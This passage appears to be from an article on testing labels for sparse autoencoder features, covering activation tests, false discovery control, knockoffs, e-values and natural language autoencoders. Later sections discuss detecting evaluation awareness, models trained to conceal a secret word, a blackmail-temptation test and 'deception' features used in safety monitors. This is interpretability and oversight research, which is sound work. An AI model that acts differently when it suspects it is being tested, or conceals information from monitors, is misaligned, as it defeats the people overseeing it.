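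The researchers tested the result on 300 new features in each of six layers. A language model wrote ten sentences from each label, and a sentence succeeded if it pushed the feature above half its recorded maximum. These are the success rates, with labels from Neuronpedia's default model (GPT-4o mini) and two stronger ones for comparison:

| Model and layer | Default | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
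|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 21.0% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 31 | 27.8% | 49.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 33.9% | 54.5% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 27.9% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, 10 | 37.6% | 35.3% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, 22 | 16.2% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

In one example, GPT-5 labelled a Llama feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence written from that label, about an analyst who *checks*, *signs* and *sends*, didn't activate the feature. SAEExplainer labelled the same feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". A text with three such titles, including *She Hates Paris*, produced an activation of 12.44, compared with a recorded maximum of 2.97.

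The analyst sentence is strong evidence against GPT-5's label, because it contains three of the verbs the label describes. The evidence for the new label is weaker, since the text combines the word with film titles. Testing *She Loves Paris* as a title and "my brother hates Mondays" as an ordinary remark would separate the two.

The training also favours narrow labels. If a feature fires on every day of the week but most strongly on Wednesday, "Wednesday" will score at least as well as "days of the week", because the score is a maximum and doesn't penalise what the label leaves out. The researchers saw signs of this trade-off when they increased the number of candidates from two to ten. More of the generated sentences activated the feature, but the labels became worse at identifying text that the model wrote with the feature amplified.

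Another of the study's tests does use negatives, but the prompt specifies texts "completely unrelated" to the label, so they have the same weakness as random passages. The human evaluation is more convincing because the wrong answers were similar in meaning to the right ones but had zero activation. Three people each read 50 anonymous labels and, for each label, chose which of two texts would activate the feature. Guessing would give 25 correct answers, and they averaged 43.7 with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels.

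Meng and colleagues scored their verbaliser by asking a judge whether its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's, without measuring activations. The largest version agreed on 56% of a broad sample of 1,000 features. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness; a labeller that had learned Neuronpedia's mistakes would also agree with it.

### When one model writes the label, the passages and the verdict

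By default, InterpAgent uses the same language model in every role, as Ma and colleagues did with Gemini. That model will tend to vary only the factors it has already identified as possible explanations. It may therefore set most of the passages with lies in court and most of the honest ones elsewhere, and writing more passages from the same prompt won't fix this.

The model may also repeat certain words. If the liars in its examples often *smirk* and the honest characters rarely do, a feature for *smirk* will look like a feature for deception. A classifier that only counts words can detect this. If it can tell positives from controls in examples it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ in vocabulary, and someone should check whether the words that differ could explain the activations.

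A third problem is that the agent can keep revising until a label passes. InterpAgent's released settings allow up to three rounds, ending early once a label reaches 80% accuracy and the model's confidence reaches 85%. With 24 passages, 80% accuracy means at least 20 correct predictions, which a label that is right 70% of the time will reach in about 11% of tests. Over three rounds, it has a 30% chance of reaching 20 at least once, even if the revisions don't improve it.

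Some separation between the roles reduces all three problems:

1. Show the top-activating examples, without the proposed label, to a person or to a model from another developer, and ask for rival labels.
2. Write passages that separate the label from its rivals, and save them before measuring any activations.
3. Let the agent revise as often as it likes on one set of passages. Then fix the wording and test it once on a fresh set with different words and scenes.
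4. Have people who can't see the activations check a random sample of the passages. If they check 100 and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%.

If the label fails the final test and the agent revises it again, the revised label needs another fresh test set. Otherwise the final set has also been used for revision, and passing it is much weaker evidence that the label is correct.

### Chance results in 16,384 tests

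Suppose a team tests a label for each of 16,384 features, and none of the labels has a real effect. At the usual 5% significance level, about 819 labels (0.05 × 16,384) would still pass by chance.

If 2,000 of the labels have a real effect and the test detects 80% of those, 1,600 pass correctly and about 719 pass by chance, so 31% of the labels that pass are mistakes. The expected value of this share is the *false discovery rate*. Dividing the 5% level by the number of tests would make even one mistake unlikely, but each label would then need a p-value below 0.000003, which the sign-flip test can't produce with fewer than 20 word pairs. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict because it allows a few mistakes in a long list of labels that pass.

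Correcting for chance doesn't remove confounds, so it helps with labels only if each test compares the label with a rival.

### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with *knockoffs*, which are artificial copies of the features. The experiment looked for features related to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia 70M. Each knockoff imitates the way a real feature correlates with the others, but has no connection of its own to whether a review is positive. A regression then predicts the sentiment from all 1,024 variables, and each feature gets the score

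$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where *β* is the weight of the real feature and *β̃* the weight of its knockoff. For a feature with nothing to add, either weight is equally likely to be larger, so *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −*t* therefore estimates how many of those above *t* got there by chance. The method chooses the lowest threshold *t* for which

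$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

It selected 129 features. The proportion of false discoveries is guaranteed to average at most 10% over repeated experiments, but it could be higher among these 129.

The guarantee also requires knockoffs that follow the same joint distribution as the real features. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, but many SAE features are usually zero. One of the ten highest-ranked features, for example, fired on only 5% of the sentences. The 10% is therefore approximate, and the size of the error is unknown.

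Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but the fact that they weren't selected doesn't establish this. A feature can go unselected because another carries the same information, because the test lacked the power to detect it, or because it represents something other than sentiment, such as film titles.

### E-values

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (2026) introduced a different method, which uses ablation to test whether a model needs a feature for a task. Researchers can check the results as they arrive and stop whenever they like. Doing so with ordinary p-values would increase the number of false positives.

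The method uses *e-values*. As *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) explains, an e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect. Large values are therefore evidence of an effect, and a value of 20 is enough to reject the hypothesis of no effect at the 5% level.

A simple way to test a label is to keep a running score based on a fair bet. The score starts at 1. Each prompt multiplies it by 1.5 if ablating the feature damages the answer more than ablating a control feature does, and by 0.5 if it damages the answer less. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average score stays at 1, and the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the experiment runs. If ablating the feature does more damage on each of the first eight prompts, the score reaches 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

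With *K* candidates, a procedure called e-BH selects the largest group of *k* features whose e-values are all at least

$$\frac{K}{0.05\,k}$$

This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%, whenever the researcher stops testing and however the features depend on each other. Khera applied it to 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small, using sentences for the model to complete, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The method selected six features, so each needed an e-value of at least 297. Knockoffs selected none on the same data. The counts don't show that one method is better, because knockoffs test whether a feature is associated with an outcome, while Khera's ablations test whether removing the feature changes the outcome.

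Neither method tests the wording of a label. If someone shuffled the labels among the features, both methods would select the same features. Five of Khera's six features had published interpretations that fit the task, which is encouraging, but the procedure didn't use those interpretations.

An experimenter can adapt the bet to test whether a feature responds to a concept or to a word associated with it. For "deception", each round compares a passage that contains a lie but not the word *lied* with an honest passage that contains the word. The e-value rises if the passage with the lie activates the feature more strongly, falls if the honest passage does, and stays the same if they tie. An agent can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If it revises the label, the e-value must restart at 1 with new pairs, and the revised label counts as another candidate in *K*.

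### Descriptions of single activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the *Natural Language Autoencoder* (NLA) in May 2026. It writes a new description for each internal state, whereas an SAE feature has the same label in every text. One language model, the verbaliser, turns the state into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In three Claude models, the rebuilt states accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

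Minimal pairs can test these descriptions too. At the final *it* in the vase passages, the description should mention a lie or a false accusation when Mara broke the vase, but not when the cat did. It should still mention the lie when it is generated from the last token of a paraphrase such as "After knocking over the vase, Mara blamed the cat". The verbaliser's output varies from run to run, so the experimenter could generate ten descriptions per passage and have a judge who can't see the passage mark which ones mention deception. The share that do then replaces the activation, and the analysis by pairs stays the same.

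Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests of evaluation awareness come close to this design. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any description said that the model was being tested. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's output never mentioned a suspicion of being tested. Pushing the internal state towards or away from evaluation awareness changed the rate in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried.

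They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a request from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within the noise. The rewriting also made the question chattier and removed the letters from the answer options. A chatty version that was still clearly an exam question would show how much of the change came from realism.

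Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%. This shows that the grader's judgments match human ones, but not that the descriptions are correct. In a test built to tempt the model into blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model's written reasoning revealed it, so the method also misses cases.

Translating the descriptions into French, paraphrasing them or reordering their points made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models probably weren't passing information through quirks of wording. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text, and training didn't reduce them. One description of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims were more likely to be true if they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or if they recurred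 at neighbouring tokens.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an internal state, which it can do while still describing the state wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this by changing one claim at a time in descriptions from a natural language autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. Of 1,517 claims, only about 2% had a detectable effect on reconstruction when changed. The true share is probably higher, because a related check succeeded only 28% of the time in detecting a topic known to be present. Even so, a good reconstruction score is little evidence that any particular detail is correct.

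A verbaliser might also infer the lie from the rest of the passage, even if the model hadn't recognised it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that publicly released NLAs largely summarise their input. A control for this keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an NLA to three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The NLA gave three different answers for the same text, which it couldn't have done by only summarising the text.

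An NLA may also be able to describe the difference within a pair directly. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's internal state from that of a version trained to conceal a word, and gave the result to an NLA. The NLA's description revealed the concealed word for most of the models. A natural next experiment would be to subtract the internal state for the honest vase passage from the state for the deceptive one, with differences between two honest passages as the control.

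### Which labels to test fully

Most labels don't need every test. The full procedure, with rival labels, fresh passages and human checks, makes the most sense when someone will act on the label, a plausible rival would lead to a different action, and the label is too abstract to check with simple word searches. A "deception" feature in a safety monitor meets all three conditions. A feature labelled "French text" might instead respond to common French words, but a company that uses it to send messages to French-speaking staff would do the same under either label.

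For the rest, an automated screen can find the worst failures cheaply. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured their loop's cost at $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini and estimated $0.12 with GPT-5.4. At those rates, screening all 16,384 features would cost about $100 with GPT-4o mini or $2,000 with GPT-5.4. The screen should at least write passages from each label, insert the feature's top tokens into unrelated text along with matched neutral words, and flag labels that fail either check.

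Running the full test on a random sample of the other labels, including some that passed the screen, is also useful because it gives an estimate of how likely an untested label is to be wrong. If 60 out of 200 fail, the failure rate in the whole set is about 30%, give or take 6 percentage points.
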